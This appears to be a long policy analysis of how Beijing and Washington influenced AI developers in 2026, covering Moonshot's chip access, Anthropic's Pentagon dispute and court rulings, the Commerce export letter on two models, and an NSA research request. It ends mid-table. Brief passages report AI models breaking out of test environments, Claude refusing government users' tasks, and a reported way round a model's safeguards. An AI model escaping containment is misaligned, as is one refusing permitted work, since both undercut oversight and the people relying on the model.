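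Moonshot kept looking for chips. In early November it was reportedly trying to rent them from European cloud providers, which American law still allowed (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Documents seen by Bloomberg showed a deal to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

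The American rule of 19 November requires a licence for computing power equal to about 750 or more of Nvidia's H100 chips. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia in the week the rule came out, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times reports that Moonshot now expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

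In early December the rule was just over two weeks old, too new for any effect on Moonshot's ownership or research to show. It cannot have caused Beijing's plan to vet Moonshot's American investors or the CAC's inquiry, because those came earlier, in April and September.

The rule has already changed Moonshot's options for getting chips. Renting them in Indonesia or Europe didn't require a Chinese import licence, but the main legal way left to get powerful Nvidia chips in quantity is to bring H200s into mainland China, which requires a licence from Chinese officials. Moonshot could also use a state-backed computing centre, or compete with every other Chinese developer for Huawei's chips. This gives Beijing more leverage over the company than it had in October, even if no official has yet used it.

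During 2027 it should become easier to see whether officials turn their leverage into control. If they grant Moonshot import licences on condition that it takes a state investor or works on a project they have chosen, the American rule will have helped them impose that condition. Developers that already own enough chips in China would be a useful comparison, because they face the same travel and export rules as Moonshot but lose less under the American rule. A condition imposed only on companies that used to rent chips abroad would be hard to explain by Beijing's general tightening.

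### What the developers still decide

Sorted by form of involvement, the changes are very uneven.

| Form of involvement | Evidence up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support | City funds invested in Z.ai after its listing, but state funds also backed developers that Washington had not listed |
| Dependence on state purchases | Military procurement records name DeepSeek; how much developers earn from the state is unclear |
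| Permission | New or stricter for travel, foreign takeovers, American capital, transfers of models abroad and imported chips |
| Direction of research | Officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips; no report of an order to start or stop a project |
| Ownership | State funds hold minority stakes in some developers; no reported takeover |

Permission is the form of control that has grown most clearly, but it is also the easiest for outsiders to see. A journalist can learn about a cancelled trip or a blocked sale from the people affected. A quiet request to drop a line of research might never become public, because the managers who received it would have good reason to keep it secret. The row on research may therefore understate what officials do.

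The developers still behave like competing businesses. They sell online services to foreigners, look for their own computing power and compete on price. DeepSeek cut its prices by up to 60% in September, and on 20 October, four days after Beijing proposed the new export controls, it published the software it uses to run its models, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). FDD notes that Z.ai has released products with hacking-related abilities similar to those of Mythos, although officials were worried about such abilities.

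Open release is probably the most valuable freedom Chinese developers have kept, since it is how their models won many of their foreign users. Under the October proposal, open release would require a licence. Officials have promised to make these licences automatic, but the ministry could later change its mind and refuse one for a model it wanted to keep in China.

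## What happens when an American AI developer refuses the military's terms?

Outsiders can see very little of what Chinese AI developers do for the armed forces. American developers announce their military contracts, and in 2026 a dispute over one of them went to two courts. The case left an unusually full record of how a government treats a developer that refuses the military's terms.

### How the developers became military suppliers

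In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using them to develop weapons or hurt people, but said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

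American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let these agencies use Claude for things it forbade other customers to do, including offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

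The companies often cited international rivalry but named China only some of the time. OpenAI mentioned no foreign rival when it explained its 2024 change. Google's Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of a global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead, without naming a competitor. Meta named China as a country racing to build its own open models. OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril also named it in December 2024, when they announced a partnership on defence against drones. These statements aren't strong evidence of motive, since a company that wanted defence revenue would have reason to mention China even if it wasn't worried.

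A developer can worry about China and still refuse the military's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter chip controls for years. In his statement refusing the Pentagon's terms, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which had been in its military terms from the start. These barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would identify a target, decide that the conditions for attack had been met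 and launch the weapon itself.

Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone. He also objected that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was about who gets to rule out a use and did not affect any planned operation.

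On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), told his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

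Those threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to the armed forces and the other treats it as essential to them. A designation takes business away from a developer, whereas the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth did not use, would have imposed full state control by letting officials dictate what the company supplied.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and within days his chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

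Negotiations were still going on when Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors on 26 March, and ruled all three unlawful on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

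| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
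| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, because Anthropic got a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can stand mainly because the two laws differ on who must pose the risk. Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems, and the Pentagon's instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Judge Lin found that an American company arguing openly about its contract did not fit. Section 4713 has no such requirement, and Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review decisions made under it. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.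 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary on an AI news site.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that can stop it from doing what a user wants, and that this counted as manipulating a product so as to deny its function. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

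Katsas relied on two things. Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. And after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture. Michael wrote that the questioning made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

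Judge Lin reviewed much the same events and found little significance in them. The model refusals in her record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation. The restrictions on the two reserved uses existed only as written terms. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

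The majority answered that the military will need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. This is reasonable. The Pentagon tests every model before using it, but no test covers every situation a soldier might meet, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed.

But the same reasoning covers every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government's lawyers conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, also described Claude as a black box, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Anthropic differed from other developers in that it had refused the Pentagon's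 terms.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering. She thought Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

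The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to explain away, since it concerns why the same officials did the same thing in the same week. The majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without being punished for it. In the passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority said that the Pentagon had even given the company a contract and acted only when it refused a term. Lin made the reverse argument, that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years without trouble and nobody had called the company a risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

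The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism. The other evidence favours Lin, at least on the broader measures. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown. It's also hard to see how concern about military software could justify ordering housing and health agencies to stop using Claude. But the Washington court was not reviewing Trump's ban, and a department that only wanted a reliable supplier might still have dropped Anthropic from its own systems.

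Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

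### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected government should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the armed forces would have to fight under differing private rules that they could not change. Katsas agreed that it is the President and the Secretary who must "determine how best to balance the competing risks".

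Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander who had to telephone a company in San Francisco during an attack would see this as giving the company a veto.

People who distrust the Pentagon can still oppose letting AI companies set the limits on military use. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* accepts that restrictions on use are legal and common, but objects to private firms deciding basic questions of privacy and national security, which it calls "reverse regulation". A company that sets a good limit can later drop it, as OpenAI and Google did.

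Anthropic's argument starts from a seller's knowledge of its product. An engineer who says that a bridge will not carry tanks isn't claiming command of the army, and Amodei similarly described the limit on autonomous weapons as a judgment about how Claude behaves and fails. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because Claude might be quite good at it and the objection is mostly moral.

Anthropic's moral objection has to rest on a seller's freedom to decline work. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) takes that argument further than the company did. Anthropic builds its values into Claude during training, so meeting the Pentagon's demands would have required making a new model with different values. Özden argues that a 2023 Supreme Court decision, which protected a web designer from having to create sites for same-sex weddings, also protects a developer from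 having to make such a model. The argument would matter most if the government used the Defense Production Act to compel a developer to retrain a model.

The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else and repeatedly offered to help it switch. Judge Lin also held that the department could choose any supplier. A buyer that only wanted different terms could have let the contract end. The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is a good reason to turn down Anthropic's product, but a much weaker reason to punish the company's dealings with other customers.

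### What the other developers signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It published parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

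The weapons clause mostly restates rules that already bind the Pentagon. The main one, a 2023 directive, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic's term would have stayed the same if the directive changed. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

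OpenAI put more weight on how it delivers the models. It runs them in the cloud rather than installing them on weapons, keeps its own safety filters, and involves engineers with security clearances. These safeguards could restrain the military more than a sentence in a contract does, because a filter can block a request. But on the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, blocking requests makes a supplier a risk, whatever its motives. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

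Other developers accepted similar terms. Axios reported that xAI agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems a few days before the deadline. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement covering any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly stated that the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

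The dates only partly support the idea that Anthropic's punishment frightened other developers into accepting the military's terms. xAI had agreed before the designation, and OpenAI was probably well into its talks by then, so at most Hegseth's earlier threat influenced them. Google signed afterwards and may have had Anthropic's example in mind, though it had given up its weapons pledge a year earlier. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

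### How strong a lever is military purchasing?

The Pentagon's direct contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year, which is about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Other Pentagon work reached the company through contractors such as Palantir, but a developer of this size could lose the department as a customer with little effect on its revenue.

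Hegseth's order to contractors threatened far more, because many large companies sell something to the American military and all of them would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency.

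These are the company's own estimates, made for a lawsuit in which larger losses helped its case. But even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times the most the Pentagon could have spent with Anthropic in a year under the contract. Most of the government's leverage came from its power over other companies, and Lin ruled that neither Hegseth nor the law he cited could extend the ban to those companies' unrelated business.

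The designation that survived is narrower. It bars the military from using Claude and contractors from using it in their work for the military, but contractors may still use it elsewhere. Some may avoid it in all their work anyway. Lawyers at Blank Rome have suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

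Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government replied in San Francisco that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the broader measures by then. But the narrower designation was in force the whole time, so the growth suggests that a developer with Anthropic's commercial sales can survive exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. It doesn't show how much faster the company would have grown without the designation.

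The government also turned out to need Anthropic. In April, a month after the designation, the company told officials about Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency, which is itself part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it, as did NASA, and Amodei discussed working together with senior White House officials. Officials who had called Anthropic untrustworthy were still willing to use its best model when they had no equivalent. (They could also restrict its sales by other means, as the export order in June showed.)

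Anthropic looks much like the firm in Ahn and Ludema's shielding model that can refuse a state order and survive on revenue from private customers, and it kept its two limits. A start-up that earns most of its revenue from defence work would be in a much weaker position. It might never refuse publicly, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling it would have less chance of winning in court if it did.

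## Does Washington now decide what American AI developers may release or research?

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, the company could still sell its models to everyone else. But in June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led it to withdraw its two newest models worldwide for almost three weeks. Most of Washington's other attempts to influence releases and research that year were voluntary arrangements or private requests, and some are known only from unnamed sources.

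| Date in 2026 | Measure | Could the developer lawfully refuse? | How outsiders know about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on testing models before release | Yes | Published text |
| 12–30 June | Licence requirement for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Public statements by Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
| 26 June | Request to release OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to vetted partners first | Apparently yes | The developer's own announcement |
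| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Yes | Published text |
| Reported 3 December | Request to pause research on breaking encryption | Probably | Unnamed sources, disputed by the agency |
| Reported 6 December | Several models "rejected or pulled back" | Unclear | One news report that names no source |

### Voluntary testing before release

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models that are unusually good at hacking. It gave officials 60 days to design a testing arrangement with developers. A developer with a new model would first ask whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides this using a classified test of the model's hacking skills.

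If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sending it to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it before the public does. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

On paper, a developer can skip every step. The order also states that it is not intended to authorise mandatory licences for new models. This means only that this part of the order creates no new licensing power, although the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes it to rule out compulsory licensing. Later clauses preserve agencies' existing legal powers and deny developers any right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence ten days later without contradicting the order.

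It is hard to establish how the voluntary system works in practice. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The White House cyber office later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies that want to become trusted partners but don't know how the government picks them. If officials largely choose these partners, they influence who a developer's first customers are, even when they have no say over the model's release.

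### How a rule about foreigners shut two models down for everyone

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's "is-informed letter" at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The department can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence for a particular export, without issuing a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was.

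The Commerce Department applied the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States to people using a model over the internet. An internet address may reveal roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

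Voluntary testing had not protected Anthropic. In the weeks before the launch, the company had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to try to break Fable's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company then reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

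Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government gave it only verbal evidence and published no technical case, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

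The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. That would be a greater permanent power than the government claims under the executive order.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Fable remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Miller). Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

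The controls lasted 18 days. The government influenced what Anthropic sold as well as when, because the company changed its safeguards before officials let Fable back on the market.

The legal basis was shaky. Commerce relied on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the concern about military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but they know of no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner in every country. They also note that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power.

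Beijing's October proposal, by contrast, would not apply export controls to foreigners' online use of Chinese models, so on this point Washington claimed more power over its developers than Beijing has proposed.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order. Because Commerce withdrew the controls the customer wanted struck down, a court may never rule on whether the order was lawful. The department could then impose the same controls on another model.

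Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the order also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries, without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They advise such countries to hedge, partly by using open models, many of them Chinese, that nobody can switch off from abroad. An American developer whose foreign customers are considering this has good reason to settle its next disagreement with Washington quietly.

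### Requests with an order in the background

Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Mayer Brown describes what is evidently the same launch without naming the company. On 26 June, the developer announced that it had previewed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected a wider release within weeks.

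OpenAI agreed while Fable was still off the market, so it knew what officials could do to a developer that refused. But it might have agreed anyway, because a developer that is worried about a model may welcome a request to go slowly. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months without being ordered to.

American courts distinguish persuasion from coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not threaten companies to suppress someone else's speech. A developer using this rule would have to sue its own regulator and prove there had been a threat, which is difficult if its only evidence is a phone call. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the executive order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

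Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with developers on secret safety measures in August, after AI models had broken out of test environments. The companies also wanted to keep their federal contracts and were proposing ways to do so, while lawmakers complained that the strategy was ad hoc.

The best-known voluntary arrangement gives officials little direct control. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,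 summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

That is hard to reconcile with steadily increasing government control. But officials can invoke a promise later, as they did in December.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers.

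The companies reported their findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause, but they restricted access to the findings, kept their methods and the exact dates secret, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop cryptography research, and to confine any future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Three days later VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, instead attributed the request to the Trump administration and dated the private talks to the summer. He added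 that Google had also reported progress to the government, "to a lesser extent", and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause.

Two news organisations reported much the same thing, which is decent evidence that some official asked for something, though they may have spoken to the same people. There is also a hint in the joint statement, where Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That would be an odd thing to bring up if nobody had suggested slowing down. The secrecy is weaker evidence, because security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until people have had time to fix it.

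If officials did ask, the companies could probably have refused. No general American law seems to let the NSA forbid a private company from working on a mathematical problem. The agency has run into this limit before. In 1981, a study group formed at its urging recommended that academics voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The Commerce Department may have more power over research than the NSA, because another letter like the one in June could keep foreign scientists away from an unreleased model they were helping to build.

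VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If that fear was the reason for the request, the request is the clearest case so far of rivalry with China leading Washington to intervene in what an American developer studies. But officials would have had reason to worry about flaws in the encryption Americans use even if no rival was looking for them.

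### Were other models blocked in secret?

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it.

He names no model, date or source for this claim. "Rejected" suggests that officials have a veto, which the executive order does not give them. But it could describe a developer that asked for advice, was told its model was too dangerous and decided to wait. "Pulled back" could refer to Fable and Mythos, in which case part of the claim is already public.

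A single confirmed case of a developer shelving a model it wanted to release because officials said no, without any legal order, would show that a supposedly voluntary review was in effect a licence. Developers have little reason to disclose such a case, since it would reveal that their product had failed a security review. For now, the claim is plausible but too vague to count as evidence that Washington routinely decides what they may release.

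### Spies, civilians and the White House

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate federal work on AI. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The force's other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

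VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton. Trump's announcement described coordination and outreach to companies, consumers and religious organizations, and gave the group no power to stop a release.

The first prominent intervention by Clayton, the intelligence chief, was coordinated with the White House. On 5 December, after a week of confusing warnings had sent cryptocurrency prices down, the White House promoted a statement from him alongside the companies' statement on encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that he said it was critical that developers act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". He could now judge developers by their own promise to police themselves.

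The civilian alternative is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and tests models, including foreign ones. In July, it and its British counterpart published an assessment of the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe in detail. That assessment makes it hard to accept VandeHei's claim that only the NSA has the technical skill to test leading models, although the NSA certainly has far more staff and secret tools.

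Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the institute that houses the center, and does not name the center. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that staff there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the center's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

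The choice of testing office matters to developers. A standards body can publish its methods and let a company dispute the results, but the NSA sets its threshold for a covered model through a classified process. A White House office can also weigh a test result against the president's other interests and his feelings about the company.

### Control without shares

None of these powers depends on the government owning part of a developer, although talk of government stakes surfaced in June 2026. Washington had already become a shareholder in other industries. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. The single "golden share" in US Steel that it had obtained two months earlier cost much less and carries no claim on profits, but it gives the government more control because it lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or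 closing plants.

Ordinary shares would give Washington even less influence at some AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so a government with 10% of the company's stock could not outvote him. To gain control, Washington would have to buy whole companies, change their voting rules or negotiate special rights like those it holds at US Steel.

There is still a serious argument for public ownership. If AI makes its owners extraordinarily rich while everyone else bears the risk of unemployment or accidents, the public should get some of the profit. A government with full control of a developer could also order a delay that a private company would avoid for fear of losing customers to a rival. And it could lawfully see what the company was doing at all times, so it would depend less on phone calls and emergency letters.

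A government that owns shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest, because it also regulates the company. Officials would have to decide whether to delay a model when the delay would reduce the value of the state's shares. They might also regulate the company less strictly than its competitors. Foreign customers, who have seen Fable disappear overnight, would have even more reason to regard the developer as an arm of the US government. Public ownership also does not guarantee caution, since a government that fears losing to China may rush as much as any other shareholder.

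In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that Washington would get most of what it wanted without taking over AI companies. They argued that a single government project to build AI was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. They expected officials to use more and more policy tools as national security worries grew, until regulation became hard to tell apart from nationalisation. They saw full nationalisation as a last resort.

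Much of 2026 fits this forecast. The companies remain private, and officials have used export law, early access and private requests, nearly always citing security. The boundaries also blurred as predicted when OpenAI staged its launch at the government's request while Commerce was still restricting Anthropic.

Cheng and Katzke's forecast that control would build up fits events less well, because Lutnick dropped the strongest measure after 18 days and the September accord left developers to supervise themselves. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, since almost anything a government does to a developer could count as using a lever of control. A better test is whether officials keep the power to block developers after an emergency has passed. Commerce has withdrawn its controls on Fable and Mythos but has not renounced the legal theory behind them, so any developer planning a release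 now has to allow for the possibility of another letter.

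## Is outside pressure the cause, or would governments have moved in anyway?

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 has at least three possible explanations. Officials may have feared that China would obtain Fable and Mythos. They may have thought the models too dangerous for anyone to use without better safeguards, whether or not a foreign rival existed. Or the administration may have wanted to hurt a company it was already fighting in court. While the order was still in force, Fortune (2026) suggested that it might have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners, and noted that President Trump had called the firm an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company".

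Outside pressure, the technology itself and domestic politics could each explain most of what Beijing and Washington have done to their developers, but they lead to different predictions.

| Suspected cause | When control should tighten | Which firms it should hit hardest | What countries outside the rivalry should do |
|---|---|---|---|
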